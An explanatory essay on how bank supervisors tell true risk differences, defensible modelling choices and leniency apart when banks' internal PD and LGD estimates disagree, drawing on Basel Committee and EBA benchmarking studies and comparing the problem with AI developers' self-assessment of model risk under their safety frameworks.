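# Telling defensible modelling differences from optimism when risk estimates disagree

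## Why banks and AI developers estimate their own risk, and who compares the results

Banks and developers of advanced AI models both estimate the risks that their own business creates, and outsiders rely on the results. A bank estimates how likely its borrowers are to stop paying. Its supervisor, the public authority that oversees it, uses the estimate to work out how much capital the bank must keep to absorb losses. An AI developer estimates how much its newest model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, and uses the estimate to decide which safeguards the model needs before release. Institutions often reach different estimates for similar risks, or even for the same risk, and this spread is known as dispersion.

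Risk estimates can differ for harmless reasons, such as one bank lending to sounder firms than another or two competent analysts reading limited data differently. But the institution making the estimate usually benefits when it is low, so outsiders have reason to question how a low estimate was reached. European bank supervisors have had a legal duty to look into this since 2013, and they have data and a yearly routine for doing so. For AI developers, the problem is newer and there is much less evidence.

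### Capital and risk weights

Banks mostly lend money they owe to others, chiefly depositors. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses. It consists of shareholders' money, profits the bank has kept, and some kinds of debt whose holders have agreed to be repaid only after depositors. If a bank has $8 of capital and $100 of loans, it can lose $8 before it owes everyone else more than it owns.

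How much capital a bank needs should depend on whom it has lent to. Central banks and supervisors on the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision agree minimum standards, which governments then write into law. These standards assign each loan a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky it is. A loan of 100 with a risk weight of 50% counts as 50, and the sum of a bank's weighted loans is its risk-weighted assets, or RWA. Trading and operational risks add to the total, but loans make up most of it at most banks. Total capital must be at least 8% of RWA, and US federal regulations (eCFR) set the same minimum. Supervisors add further buffers on top.

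A bank's reported capital ratio is its capital divided by its risk-weighted assets (RWA). The bank can therefore improve the ratio by raising more capital, which is expensive, or by reducing RWA. It can reduce RWA by lending to safer borrowers or by estimating that the same borrowers are less risky.

Most banks have little room to do the second, because they use the standardised approach, under which supervisors set the risk weights. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* standard sets out the alternative, the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, under which a bank with its supervisor's permission may use its own estimates to determine the capital it needs for a loan. The two estimates that matter most here are the probability of default (PD) and the loss given default (LGD). PD is the chance that a borrower defaults within a year. The bank sorts its borrowers into grades and gives each grade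 a PD, which should reflect the average default rate over a long run of years. LGD is the share of the loan that the bank loses if the borrower defaults, after it has sold any collateral and recovered what it can. The calculation also uses the amount outstanding at default and, for loans to companies, the remaining life of the loan.

Under the foundation version of IRB, a bank estimates PD and the supervisor supplies LGD, while under the advanced version the bank estimates both. The Basel Committee's *IRB approach* standard, in its chapter on risk components, now sets LGD at 40% for ordinary unsecured loans to non-financial companies under the foundation version. It also sets a minimum PD of 0.05% under both versions, so that no company is treated as practically riskless.

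The case for letting banks estimate their own risk is partly that a bank sees its borrower's accounts and payment record, while a supervisor who sets one risk weight for a whole category of firms does not. A single weight also encourages banks to lend to the riskier firms in a category, because those loans require no more capital than loans to solid firms and earn higher interest. The Basel Committee wrote in *Finalising Basel III* (2017) that internal models should measure risk more accurately than standard weights do. It also conceded there that banks have an incentive to minimise risk weights when their own models set their capital, and that some assets, such as loans to borrowers who hardly ever default, cannot be modelled reliably.

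The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervisors, reports how much lending falls under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, in which banks use their own risk estimates. Its latest comparison of banks' models, with data up to June 2025, put the share at a little under half of loans in good standing, after several years of decline (EBA, 2026). The share was 57.6% at the largest institutions and 13.3% at smaller ones.

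### One loan, two estimates

The money at stake is easy to work out. *Illustrative IRB Risk Weights*, an annex to the Committee's Basel II rules of 2006, lists the risk weights for given inputs. For example, on a loan of 100 to a company, with an LGD of 45% and 2.5 years to run, one bank might put the company's PD at 1% and another at 0.5%.

| | PD of 1% | PD of 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk weight | 92.32% | 69.61% |
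| RWA on a loan of 100 | 92.32 | 69.61 |
| Capital at 8% of RWA | 7.39 | 5.57 |

The second bank needs €1.82 less capital per €100 lent, about a quarter less than the first bank. On €10 billion of such loans, that saves roughly €182 million. The €739 million of capital that supports €10 billion of lending at the first bank would support about €13.3 billion at the second.

Halving PD from 1% to 0.5% cuts capital by only about a quarter because PD describes an average year, while the Committee's formula sets capital for a very bad one. The formula converts PD into the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand would be worse. That share is about 14.0% for a PD of 1% and 9.8% for a PD of 0.5%. The formula then subtracts the PD, since banks cover the losses of an average year separately, leaving about 13.0% and 9.3%. Multiplying by the LGD of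 45% gives 5.86 and 4.17 on a loan of 100. A final adjustment, for the chance that a loan with more than a year to run will lose quality before it falls due, multiplies these by about 1.26 and 1.33, giving capital of 7.39 and 5.57.

The saving is proportionally larger for very safe borrowers. Lowering a PD from 0.10% to 0.05% cuts the risk weight in the same table by a third, from 29.65% to 19.65%. The difference between those PDs is one default a year among two thousand borrowers, which few banks could detect in their own records. The risk weight is proportional to LGD, so lowering the LGD from 45% to 25% on a mortgage with a PD of 1% cuts the risk weight by the same 44%, from 56.40% to 31.33%.

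None of this shows that the bank with the lower estimate is wrong. A bank that underestimates its borrowers' risk will also charge them too little interest, which gives it some reason to estimate accurately. The second bank may have information that the first lacks, or it may have averaged over a different run of years. Or it may have chosen the method that gave the lowest capital requirement from several it could justify on paper. The capital figure is 5.57 in all these cases, so a supervisor needs other evidence to tell which one applies.

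### The question in European law

In the EU, national supervisors do that job, and the European Central Bank does it for the largest banks in the euro area. The legal basis is Article 78 of the 2013 Capital Requirements Directive, *Supervisory benchmarking of internal approaches for calculating own funds requirements*. "Own funds" means capital.

In this annual procedure, the EBA defines benchmark portfolios, which are sets of exposures used as common points of comparison. Each bank that uses internal models reports what its models produce for the exposures it holds in those portfolios and explains its methods. The EBA assembles the results into benchmarks and publishes a report, which supervisors use to assess the quality of each bank's approach. The most recent round used data from the end of 2024. The EBA (2026) announced it in June 2026 and said its purpose was to help supervisors identify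 undue variability and keep competition between banks fair. Since the directive was revised in 2024, the exercise has also covered the estimates that banks make for their published accounts, so supervisors can see two estimates of PD by one bank for the same kind of lending. The accounting figure is lower in most cases, which can happen without optimism because the capital rules require margins of caution and minimum values that the accounting rules do not.

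Under the fourth paragraph of Article 78, if a bank diverges significantly from most of its peers, or if banks' approaches have so little in common that their results vary widely, the supervisor must investigate why. It must take corrective action if it can clearly identify that the bank's approach underestimates the capital required and that the underestimate is "not attributable to differences in the underlying risks".

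Under that wording, being far from its peers exposes a bank only to an inquiry, so a bank whose borrowers really are safer has nothing to fear from a low estimate once the supervisor has looked into it. The word "clearly" puts the burden on the supervisor, and suspicion alone does not trigger the duty to act. The same rule applies whether a bank underestimates its risk through carelessness or on purpose. Comparison with peers can miss a whole group of banks whose estimates are all too low, so the third paragraph tells supervisors to watch for unusually low diversity of approaches as well as unusually high.

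Under the fifth paragraph, corrective action must not lead to standard or preferred methods, create wrong incentives or cause herd behaviour. Lawmakers evidently wanted banks to go on modelling risk in their own ways, which means accepting some dispersion in the estimates. The only acceptable reason for differing estimates that the fourth paragraph mentions is a difference in underlying risk. But two banks with identical borrowers can reach different PDs by legitimate methods, and a supervisor who made them use the same method would come close to breaking the fifth paragraph. The article contains no rule for telling legitimate differences in method from illegitimate ones.

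The Basel Committee had concluded by 2017 that differences in banks' portfolios alone could not explain the wide variation in risk-weighted assets (RWA).

### How AI developers assess their own models

The developers of the most capable AI models assess themselves under policies that they largely wrote themselves. These published policies, called safety frameworks, set out which dangerous abilities a developer will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. Safety frameworks are built around capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability at which the policy requires stronger safeguards, such as filters that block certain requests or tighter protection against theft of the model. One threshold might be the ability to give serious help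 to a person with basic scientific training who wants to produce a biological weapon. When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, which reports its evaluations and its judgments of risk.

Those judgments depend on three quantities. Uplift is how much access to the model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with a stated baseline. In an invented example, if 2 people in 100 could complete some step with a search engine and 5 in 100 could do it with the model as well, the uplift is three percentage points. With a different baseline, such as an older AI model that anyone can already download, the uplift might disappear. Severity is how much harm follows if the task succeeds. Likelihood is the chance that the harm happens, which depends on uplift, how many people would try and how well the safeguards hold. Likelihood and severity are roughly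 analogous to PD and LGD, but developers have no common formula that turns the three quantities into a required level of protection. They also have almost no past catastrophes to count, whereas a bank can count last year's defaults.

AI developers assess their own risk for much the same reasons as banks. A developer has the model before anyone else does, and its staff can test versions that lack safeguards and that outsiders never see. Developers also face a similar temptation to underestimate risk. A developer that judges its model to be below a threshold can release it sooner and spend less on protecting it, while a rival that judges a similar model to be above the threshold faces the delay and expense. Developers do reach different conclusions about comparable models. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models themselves, but AI has no established equivalent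 of the yearly exercise in which European banks report on the same portfolios.

Banks and AI developers both have a stake in their own risk estimates, and an outsider sees numbers or verdicts that differ between institutions. Part of a gap may reflect a difference in true risk, meaning the actual chance and size of harm, which nobody observes directly. Another part may come from a defensible modelling choice, one that the rules allow, the evidence supports and a competent analyst with no stake could make. When an estimate is low, the rest of the gap is unwarranted leniency, whether deliberate or not. A supervisor comparing two institutions has to decide which part of the gap to accept.

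## The sources of a difference between estimates, and why the numbers alone cannot separate them

One bank's risk estimate can be lower than another's because its true risk is lower, because it made a defensible modelling choice, or because it was unduly lenient. Random error and differences in national rules can also lower an estimate, and they are easy to forget. Anyone who overlooks them will credit or blame the bank for their effects.

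### Five reasons why estimates differ

A true risk difference exists when one bank's borrowers default less often than another's, or cost the bank less when they default. The Basel Committee's *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)* (2013), a study of why risk weights differ among more than 100 large banks, also counts bankruptcy law and access to collateral as sources of real differences in risk. If courts in one country let a lender seize and sell a house within months, a bank there loses less on a defaulted mortgage than a bank in a country where the case takes years, so its lower LGD is correct. Banks also affect the risk of their own loans. One that contacts late payers promptly may lose less on the same borrowers than one that waits.

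A modelling choice is defensible if a disinterested analyst could have made it under the same rules and evidence, even if it turns out badly. The standard example is the period over which a bank averages default rates to estimate the probability of default (PD). The Basel Committee's *Regulatory consistency assessment programme (RCAP)* (2016), a follow-up study of lending to households and small firms, included meetings with 12 banks about such choices. Some averaged over a rolling window of five years. Others used the latest complete economic cycle and filled the gaps in their records with outside data. Still others used the higher of the default rate over a full cycle and the rate they forecast for a period of stress. All of them were trying to measure a long-run average, which the rules did not define precisely.

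National rules also produce differences in method that the bank does not choose. In 2013 about half of the countries in the Basel Committee's study let banks wait longer than 90 days, and up to 180, before counting a late-paying household or public body as in default. Suppose that out of 1,000 borrowers 20 fall 90 days behind, and 12 of those go on to 180 days while the other 8 catch up. A bank under the 90-day rule records a default rate of 2.0%, and a bank under the 180-day rule records 1.2%. If the bank loses 40% of each of the 12 loans and nothing on the 8, its LGD is 24% under the 90-day rule and 40% under the 180-day rule. Expected loss is 0.48% of lending either way, although minimum values for LGD can break this equality. The second bank would look optimistic if only PDs were compared, and cautious if only LGDs were. Guidelines on the definition of default that EU banks have had to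 apply since 2021 are meant to narrow such differences within the EU.

Banks estimate risk from a limited number of defaults, so their estimates contain random error. If 1,000 borrowers each have a true PD of 1%, the bank should expect 10 defaults a year, but in about 19 years out of 20 it will see anywhere from 4 to 16. Averaging over five years helps, but the result will still often lie anywhere between 0.7% and 1.3%. These ranges assume that borrowers default independently, and the error is larger in practice because defaults bunch together in recessions. Two banks with equally risky borrowers and the same method would therefore report different PDs. Mistakes add to the error. During its 2013 study, the Basel Committee visited 12 banks and found problems that it had to correct in some of the data they had sent.

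Unwarranted leniency is the part of a low estimate that these four sources do not explain, so a mistake about any of them changes the amount attributed to leniency. If a supervisor overlooks a real difference between borrowers, the bank with the safer borrowers will seem lenient. Even so, in the EBA's latest exercise, European supervisors judged around 10–13% of estimates in several portfolios to be low without justification.

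### The Basel Committee's two labels

The Basel Committee's 2013 study sorts these sources into risk-based and practice-based drivers. Risk-based drivers, such as customer mix, economic conditions and the legal process for recovering debts, produce or reflect differences in underlying risk. Practice-based drivers are differences in how banks and regulators measure risk when they calculate capital. The Committee divides these into the regulatory environment (laws, accounting standards, supervisors' readings of the Basel rules) and the methods that banks choose. Its later summary of this work, *RCAP Thematic assessments*, uses the same two labels.

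The risk-based label corresponds closely to true risk. The practice-based label covers national rules, defensible choices and leniency, and its subdivision separates out only the national rules. A bank that averages over fifteen years for good reasons and a bank that picks fifteen years because that gives a lower estimate have both made a methodological choice. Random error has no label of its own, and researchers who compare estimates for the same borrowers count it as practice.

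Even cautious banks add to practice-based variation. Many raise their estimates by a margin of conservatism to allow for weak data or an uncertain model, and the Basel Committee found that banks varied widely in the size of this margin and how they calculated it. A bank with a small margin may have a lower estimate than peers with large ones, even if that estimate is above its own best guess. So the 2013 finding that risk-based drivers explain up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights does not show that leniency explains the rest.

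The Committee said in a footnote that not all practice-based differences are undesirable, since different modelling will give different outcomes, but added that "different practices should not produce material differences". These statements are hard to reconcile. If two defensible averaging windows give PDs of 1.0% and 0.6%, the difference is material, but it is unclear from the footnote whether it is undesirable.

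The labels are good enough for the Committee's purpose, which was to decide where to tighten the rules, because a clearer definition of default narrows the spread whether or not banks were exploiting the old one. The labels are much less useful to a supervisor who must decide whether a particular bank with a low PD has done anything wrong.

### The split written as a formula

A simple formula shows what the supervisor is up against. Let E be the bank's estimate and R the true risk. Let M be the effect of its method, including both defensible choices and national rules, L the effect of leniency and e the effect of random error. Then

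E = R × M × L × e

M, L and e are multipliers, and each equals 1 when it has no effect. An M of 0.8 means that a defensible method gives an answer one fifth below the true risk. An L of 0.8 means that leniency takes off a fifth, while an L above 1 would mean caution beyond anything that the rules or the evidence call for. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log E = log R + log M + log L + log e

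The gap between two banks is then the sum of their differences in log R, log M, log L and log e. Attributing the gap means saying how much of it comes from each term.

The reported estimates cannot do this. Take any values of R, M, L and e whose product is the reported E. Pick any positive number c, multiply R by c and divide L by c. The product becomes

(c × R) × M × (L ÷ c) × e

and the two c's cancel, so the estimate is exactly what it was. A bank with a true PD of 1% that leniently halves its estimate reports 0.5%, and so does an honest bank whose true PD is 0.5%. The same manoeuvre works between any two of the four factors, so any amount of a gap can move from true risk to method, or from method to leniency, without changing a single reported number.

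Adding more banks does not help, because each new bank adds one reported number and four unknowns. Statisticians describe a split like this as not identified. More data of the same kind would reduce imprecision, but would not bring the supervisor any closer to knowing the split.

General knowledge rules out some extreme values of c. A PD cannot exceed 100%, and a true PD of 0.01% is implausible for a portfolio of newly opened restaurants. But this knowledge comes from outside the estimates, and the range it leaves is usually much wider than the gap in dispute.

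The formula also shows why agreement between banks is weak evidence that their estimates are accurate. Suppose one bank's borrowers have a true PD of 1% and another's have a true PD of 2%, and the second bank halves its estimate. Both report 1%, and the dispersion is zero. The Basel Committee wrote of its own comparison in 2013 that two banks may have identical RWA "both of which are based on faulty estimates", or very different RWA for portfolios that look alike but are not. If every bank is lenient by the same factor, log L is the same for all of them and cancels out of every difference, so shared leniency does not affect dispersion.

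For that reason, the recent narrowing of estimates in the EU is hard to interpret. According to the EBA, the interval around the average that held 95% of banks' corporate PDs shrank from 3.5 percentage points in 2015 to 2.5 in 2025, in a sample of 40 banks. The EBA thinks the work of regulators and supervisors may be the cause, which is plausible. But the interval would be just as narrow if banks had converged on an inaccurate figure.

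The argument applies equally to estimates other than PDs, such as an AI developer's estimate of how likely its model is to contribute to some harm.

### Three banks and several explanations

Suppose three banks lend to medium-sized companies and report average PDs of 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.5%. All three could be right if Bank A's customers are builders and restaurants, Bank B's are manufacturers, and Bank C's are manufacturers with little debt.

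Another possibility is that the three groups of borrowers are equally risky, with a true PD of 1.0%. On average, 1.0% of them defaulted each year over the past five years, and 0.4% over the ten years before that, because the firms were in better shape then. Bank A averages over the past five years and gets 1.0%. Bank B averages over all fifteen and gets 0.6%. Bank B's choice is defensible, since PD is supposed to be a long-run average and nobody could be sure that the firms had changed for good. Bank C uses the same fifteen years but leaves out the worst one, in which 2.0% of borrowers defaulted, and gets 0.5%. If it had no good reason to do so, leniency has multiplied its estimate by about 0.83.

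| | Reported PD | If the borrowers differ | If the borrowers are equally risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A | 1.0% | true PD 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Bank B | 0.6% | true PD 0.6% | 1.0% × 0.6 (method) |
| Bank C | 0.5% | true PD 0.5% | 1.0% × 0.6 (method) × 0.83 (leniency) |

Both explanations fit the three numbers exactly. If the borrowers differ, true risk accounts for the whole gap between Bank A and Bank C, and leniency for none of it. If they do not, the gap is 0.69 in natural logarithms, of which the longer window contributes 0.51 and leniency 0.18, or about a quarter.

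Many other explanations are possible. Bank C might have had a sound reason for dropping the bad year, in which case its whole shortfall comes from method. Its borrowers might be slightly safer than Bank B's, or it might have had a lucky run of years. A supervisor who suspects leniency and the Bank C managers who want to rule it out can both find values that support their case.

Whether a supervisor has to act under Article 78 depends on which explanation it accepts. If the banks' borrowers differ in risk, no bank has underestimated it. If the borrowers are equally risky, Banks B and C have both underestimated the risk, even though Bank B's method was respectable. Read literally, the duty to act covers both banks.

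The example also shows that finding the true PD and judging whether a modelling choice is defensible are separate problems. Even if the supervisor knew the true PD of all three groups, and so knew that Bank C's estimate was half what it should have been, she would not know whether the shortfall came from method or leniency. That depends on whether a disinterested analyst could have had good reasons to leave out the bad year, and she cannot determine this from default data, however much she has.

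The Basel Committee said in 2013 that not knowing the "true" levels of underlying risk was a significant challenge. It said that in many cases it could identify differences in risk-weighted assets but could not determine whether they matched differences in risk. It also warned that a bank far from its peers does not necessarily have wrong estimates, and that understanding each case would take a detailed investigation. In its 2016 study, after another large data collection, the Committee could not definitively measure how much of the variation in risk weights for household and small-business loans came from practice and how much from risk, partly because few banks sent records that covered a full economic cycle.

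The EBA found the same problem again in its 2026 report. It sorted banks into four groups by their average default rate over ten years and checked whether the groups' PDs fell into four matching bands. PDs rose with default rates on average, but the bands overlapped heavily, and in corporate lending the two groups with the lowest default rates were hard to tell apart. The EBA concluded that default rates alone do not seem to justify the spread in PDs. It suggested three possible causes, which it plans to study over the next few years: the length of the data series, margins of conservatism that differ from bank to bank, and different ways of calibrating models (setting the general level of the PDs).

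All three of those causes are methods, and each could be defensible or lenient in a particular bank. The ten-year default rate is also not the same as true risk, since it partly reflects luck and may describe borrowers the bank no longer has. The EBA's result is good evidence that something other than past defaults is affecting PDs, but it doesn't show what.

### Assumptions that can break the tie

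To separate the sources of a difference, a supervisor has to add an assumption that the reported estimates do not contain. Four such assumptions are in use or available, and each fixes or removes a different part of the formula.

A supervisor can hold risk constant by asking several banks to estimate the PD of the same borrowers. R then drops out of the comparison, so any gap must come from M, L and e. The Basel Committee used this approach in 2013, when it gave 32 banks a common list of governments, banks and large companies, reasoning that common exposures should largely eliminate risk-based differences. If Banks A, B and C all assessed the same firms and still returned 1.0%, 0.6% and 0.5%, different borrowers would be a very weak explanation for the gap, but the supervisor would still not know whether Bank C was lenient.

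The assumption may not fully hold, because two banks lending to the same company may hold different collateral, or one may pursue the debt more vigorously, so that their true LGDs differ. The test loans may also be unlike the loans that a bank mostly makes. The Basel Committee acknowledged this limitation in a similar exercise on trading portfolios, where it stressed that hypothetical portfolios show the potential variation in RWA, not the actual variation.

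Observing outcomes is the alternative when banks have no borrowers in common. The supervisor waits, counts the defaults and divides the actual default rate by the estimate, which gives the actual-to-expected or A/E ratio. If the actual rate equals R multiplied by some luck, u, then R cancels:

A/E = (R × u) ÷ (R × M × L × e) = u ÷ (M × L × e)

If the three banks' borrowers differ in risk as reported, the ratio of the observed default rate to the estimated PD should be near 1 for each bank. If all the borrowers have a true PD of 1.0%, the ratios should be near 1.0 for Bank A, 1.7 for Bank B and 2.0 for Bank C. This test works only if u is close to 1, and the Basel Committee called it a strong assumption that outcomes are a perfect proxy for risk. Small differences are especially hard to detect. Among 10,000 borrowers, Bank C's PD of 0.5% implies 50 defaults a year and Bank B's 0.6% implies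 60, but chance alone routinely moves the count by 7 in either direction, so one year of defaults is not enough to distinguish the two estimates. Outcomes, like common borrowers, also cannot be used to separate M from L.

Variation in incentives can help separate M from L when a change makes a low estimate more valuable to the bank without affecting its borrowers or the merits of its methods. Suppose Bank C reported 0.6% for years and moved to 0.5% in the quarter when its capital ratio came close to the minimum. If R, M and e stayed the same, the ratio of the new estimate to the old one measures the change in L, which is again about 0.83. But a bank that is short of capital may also stop lending to its riskiest customers, in which case R has fallen and the lower PD is justified. The method also detects only changes in leniency, so it misses a bank that has always been lenient to the same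 degree.

The last possibility is to inspect the bank's reasons for its estimates. An examiner reads the model documents, asks who chose the data and why, and judges whether the answer would have persuaded someone with nothing to gain. This works only if the documented reasons are the bank's real ones and the examiner can recognise a bad one. The Basel Committee found on its visits in 2013 that two of the 12 banks had supplied estimates based on data that did not cover the global financial crisis, which nobody could have learned from the PDs alone. Their home supervisors had already told them to rebuild the models.

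The factors can be hard to separate even under inspection. The Basel Committee noted in 2016 that a local supervisor's expectations may drive a bank's modelling choices, so what looks like the bank's decision may be a national rule. In Bank C's case, the examiner would want to know what happened in the year it left out. Leaving the year out is reasonable if a flood ruined hundreds of firms in a region where the bank has since stopped lending, but not if the year was an ordinary recession.

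## Separating out true risk: asset mix, common borrowers and later losses

Supervisors have tried three ways to remove differences in true risk from comparisons between banks. They have adjusted for the kinds of loans each bank holds, compared many banks' estimates for the same borrowers, and checked estimates against later defaults and losses. Each method uses something observable as a proxy for true risk. The remaining spread still mixes method, leniency and random error, which supervisors can't separate using the estimates alone, but its size shows how much they have left to explain.

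### Adjusting for the kinds of loans a bank holds

The simplest innocent reason for a low average risk weight is that a bank lends mostly to safe kinds of borrower. The Basel Committee's 2013 study found that average credit risk weights at 67 large banks ranged from 11% to 62% in June 2012. The Committee calculated that the same banks' averages would have ranged from 22% to 64% under Basel I, the older rules that fixed one weight for each broad class of loan. Banks could not influence the Basel I weights, so that spread came almost entirely from the classes of loan they held. Banks with high averages under the old rules also tended to have high averages under the new ones (the correlation was 0.70), which suggests that the choice of classes still mattered a great deal once banks used their own estimates.

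The Committee then isolated the effect of each bank's asset mix. It calculated the industry's average risk weight for each of nine asset classes, including lending to companies, households, banks and governments, and applied those averages to each bank's actual exposures. The result is the risk weight a bank would have if its risk weight for every class equalled the industry average. The calculation excluded loans that IRB banks keep under the standardised approach.

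The industry averages were 48% for companies, 28% for retail lending (households and some small firms) and 3% for governments. Two invented banks show how the comparison works:

| | Bank D | Bank E |
|---|---|---|
| Share lent to companies | 60% | 20% |
| Share lent to retail borrowers | 30% | 60% |
| Share lent to governments | 10% | 20% |
| Risk weight with industry averages | 37.5% | 27.0% |
| Risk weight with the bank's own estimates | 42% | 21% |

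The gap between the banks is 10.5 points using industry-average risk weights for each asset class and 21 points using their own estimates, so asset mix explains half of it. The other half comes from differences within asset classes, where Bank D's weights are above average and Bank E's are below. Bank E may lend to safer companies and households than other banks do, or it may estimate lower risk for similar borrowers.

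Across the real banks, the correlation between calculated and actual risk weights was more than 60%. In a footnote, the Basel Committee attributed about half of the variation to asset mix, based on a comparison of standard deviations. It also tentatively estimated that differences in risk and differences in practice had "perhaps equal impact" on the variation within asset classes.

Those two estimates are probably the source of the study's best-known finding, that risk explains up to three quarters of the variation in credit risk weights. The Committee did not show the calculation, so this is a reconstruction, but half from asset mix plus half of the remainder does make 75%.

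Both inputs to the three-quarters estimate are uncertain. The share of variance that one quantity accounts for in another is the square of their correlation, so a correlation of 0.6 means that mix accounts for only 36%. If half of the rest is risk, the total is 68%. The assumption that risk causes half of the variation inside asset classes matters more, and the Basel Committee gave no calculation for it. With mix still at half, the total falls to about 63% if risk causes only a quarter of the variation inside classes, and rises to about 88% if it causes three quarters. When the Committee summarised these findings in 2016, it attributed more than half of the variation to mix and left out the three-quarters estimate.

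The calculation also assumes that the industry's average for a class measures the true risk of that class. But the average consists of banks' own estimates. If most banks underestimate the risk of mortgages, the average for retail lending is too low, and a supervisor will mistake their shared leniency for low true risk when she assesses a bank full of mortgages. Nine classes are also very coarse. Average risk weights on corporate lending alone ran from 2% to 86%, and the calculation cannot show whether the banks at the two ends were lending to different sorts of company.

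A similar exercise in Europe gave a less reassuring figure. The EBA (2013) published interim results that February for 89 banks in 16 countries, with data from the end of 2011. It compared banks on a measure called the global charge, which adds expected losses to risk-weighted assets:

Global charge = (RWA + 12.5 × expected loss) ÷ exposure

Multiplying a loss by 12.5 gives the RWA that would require the same amount of capital, since 8% of 12.5 is 1. Loans already in default therefore add a lot to the top of the fraction. If a bank expects to lose 50 on a defaulted loan of 100, that loan adds 625, about as much as thirteen healthy company loans of the same size at a risk weight of 48%.

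The EBA measured the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the global charge across its sample of banks. It then adjusted for one difference between the banks after another and measured the gap again.

| Features made equal so far | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 70.0 |
| Share of lending under the standardised approach | 75.4 |
| Also the average risk weight on that lending | 61.8 |
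| Also the mix of asset classes under IRB | 46.9 |
| Also the share of IRB loans in default | 29.1 |

The final gap is 58% smaller than the original. For the 20 largest banks the reduction was 48%, and the EBA concluded that these features account for about half of the differences between banks. Each feature's share of the reduction depends partly on the order of the steps, so the table is better evidence for the total reduction than for the effect of any one feature. The first step widened the gap, because some banks' heavy use of the standardised approach had been offsetting other differences.

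The EBA's half and the Basel Committee's three quarters measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show that European banks' numbers reflected less real risk. The half that the EBA could explain includes the use of the standardised approach, which the Basel Committee classes as practice. It also includes the share of loans in default, which depends on how quickly a bank writes off bad loans as well as on how many of its borrowers fail. The half that the EBA could not explain includes real differences between borrowers in the same class, and differences in collateral and in the version of IRB that a bank uses.

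The EBA said it needed more detailed data to find out whether the remaining differences came from banks' risk profiles or from how they applied the rules, but Fox Business' *EU watchdog worried about how banks add up risks* attributed this second half of the differences to how banks calibrated their models.

The EBA repeated the figure of about 50% that December in its *Summary report on the comparability and pro-cyclicality of capital requirements* (2013). It conceded that it was very difficult to tell how far the differences came from national rules, supervisors' practices or banks' modelling choices. It also called the differences largely risk-based, a stronger claim than its own decomposition supports.

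Narrower studies by the EBA confirmed how much defaulted loans matter. In December 2013 it reported that they accounted for over half of the variation in risk weights and expected losses in the small-business and mortgage lending of 43 banks, and portfolio mix for around a third. That August, the EBA (2013) had published a separate review of lending to governments, banks and large companies, where banks have little data. A later EBA press release on such lending, carried by the financial news service Mondo Visione in 2015, attributed three quarters of the differences in global charge to mix and the share of defaulted loans. Within lending to large companies, defaulted loans explained about 40%, and the EBA thought the other 60% might come from factors specific to each bank, such as its risk management.

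Defaulted loans are easy to assess, because a bank cannot use a low PD to hide that those borrowers have already failed. But they provide little evidence of whether its PDs for the remaining borrowers are right.

### Asking many banks about the same borrowers

Adjusting for asset mix does not show whether two banks lend to similar firms within the same asset class. In its 2013 common-portfolio exercise, the Basel Committee avoided this problem by giving banks the same list of borrowers. The exercise included 32 banking groups from 13 jurisdictions, with 17 groups from Europe, seven from North America and eight from Asia and Australia. The list contained 46 governments, 77 banks and 1,287 companies. The Committee took the companies from a database of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly, so that several participants would already know each company.

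Each bank reported its PD for every borrower on the list to which it had a real exposure. Banks on the advanced approach also reported an LGD, usually for an ordinary loan without collateral. Because the exposures were real, the Committee saw estimates that banks were using to set their capital rather than guesses made for a survey. For most of the analysis it kept only borrowers that at least four banks had rated, and it dropped any borrower that a participant considered in default.

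Banks largely agreed on which borrowers were riskier. For each bank, the Committee calculated the correlation between that bank's ranking of borrowers by PD and a ranking by the median PD across all the banks. The correlation was high for most banks, particularly when the borrowers were governments, with a few outliers.

Banks agreed less on the levels of their PDs than on the ranking of borrowers. Two banks might agree that a retailer is riskier than a brewer, while one puts their PDs at 0.4% and 0.2% and the other at 0.8% and 0.4%. To turn a ranking into PDs, a bank has to assign a default rate to each of its grades, but large companies default too rarely for it to determine these rates from its own records. Many banks therefore use the historical default rates of credit rating agencies, and the Committee found that they did not all use the same rates for the same agency grade. Agreement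 on the ranking also does not rule out leniency, since a bank could cut every PD by a third without changing the order of its borrowers.

Some banks tended to give lower PDs to borrowers from their own region. They may know those borrowers better, or they may be too optimistic about them, and the exercise could not show which.

LGDs varied even more. Many banks applied one or a few fixed LGDs to a whole class of borrower, and these values differed from bank to bank. For many governments, the middle half of banks' LGDs covered a range 25 to 35 percentage points wide. A bank that assumes an LGD of 20% needs less than half the capital of a bank that assumes 45% on the same loan.

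To find out which estimate caused more of the disagreement, the Committee replaced one of them with the median and left the other alone. Suppose the median PD for a company is 1% and the median LGD is 45%, which gives a risk weight of 92.32%. One bank reports a PD of 0.5% and an LGD of 36%, which gives 55.69%, about 40% lower. Replacing the bank's PD with the median raises its risk weight to 73.86%, and the remaining shortfall of 20% is due to LGD alone. Replacing its LGD instead raises the risk weight to 69.61%, and the remaining shortfall of about 25% is due to PD alone.

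The Committee did this for every borrower and every bank, took each bank's median deviation from the benchmark, and calculated the standard deviation of those figures across banks:

| | Governments | Banks | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks' own PDs and LGDs | 110% | 43% | 22% |
| Median PD, banks' own LGDs | 57% | 31% | 16% |
| Median LGD, banks' own PDs | 31% | 24% | 14% |

Fixing LGD reduced the spread more than fixing PD did in every class. For governments, fixing LGD removed about 70% of the spread, and fixing PD removed almost 50%. If the two kinds of deviation had been unrelated, a spread of 57% from LGD and one of 31% from PD would combine to about 65%, well below the 110% that the Committee observed. So banks with low PD estimates for governments probably had low LGD estimates too, and banks with high PD estimates probably had high LGD estimates. There is no sign of this pattern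 for companies.

These results apply to the safest borrowers, whose PDs leave little room for disagreement. In the Committee's wider data on whole portfolios from more than 100 banks, PD mattered more than LGD for corporate lending.

The Committee then estimated how the disagreement affected capital ratios. Say a bank has RWA of 100 and capital of 10, a ratio of 10%. Loans to governments, banks and companies make up 40 of the RWA, and the bank's risk weights on them are 20% below the median. At median weights those loans would count as 40 ÷ 0.8 = 50, which would raise total RWA to 110 and lower the ratio to 9.1%.

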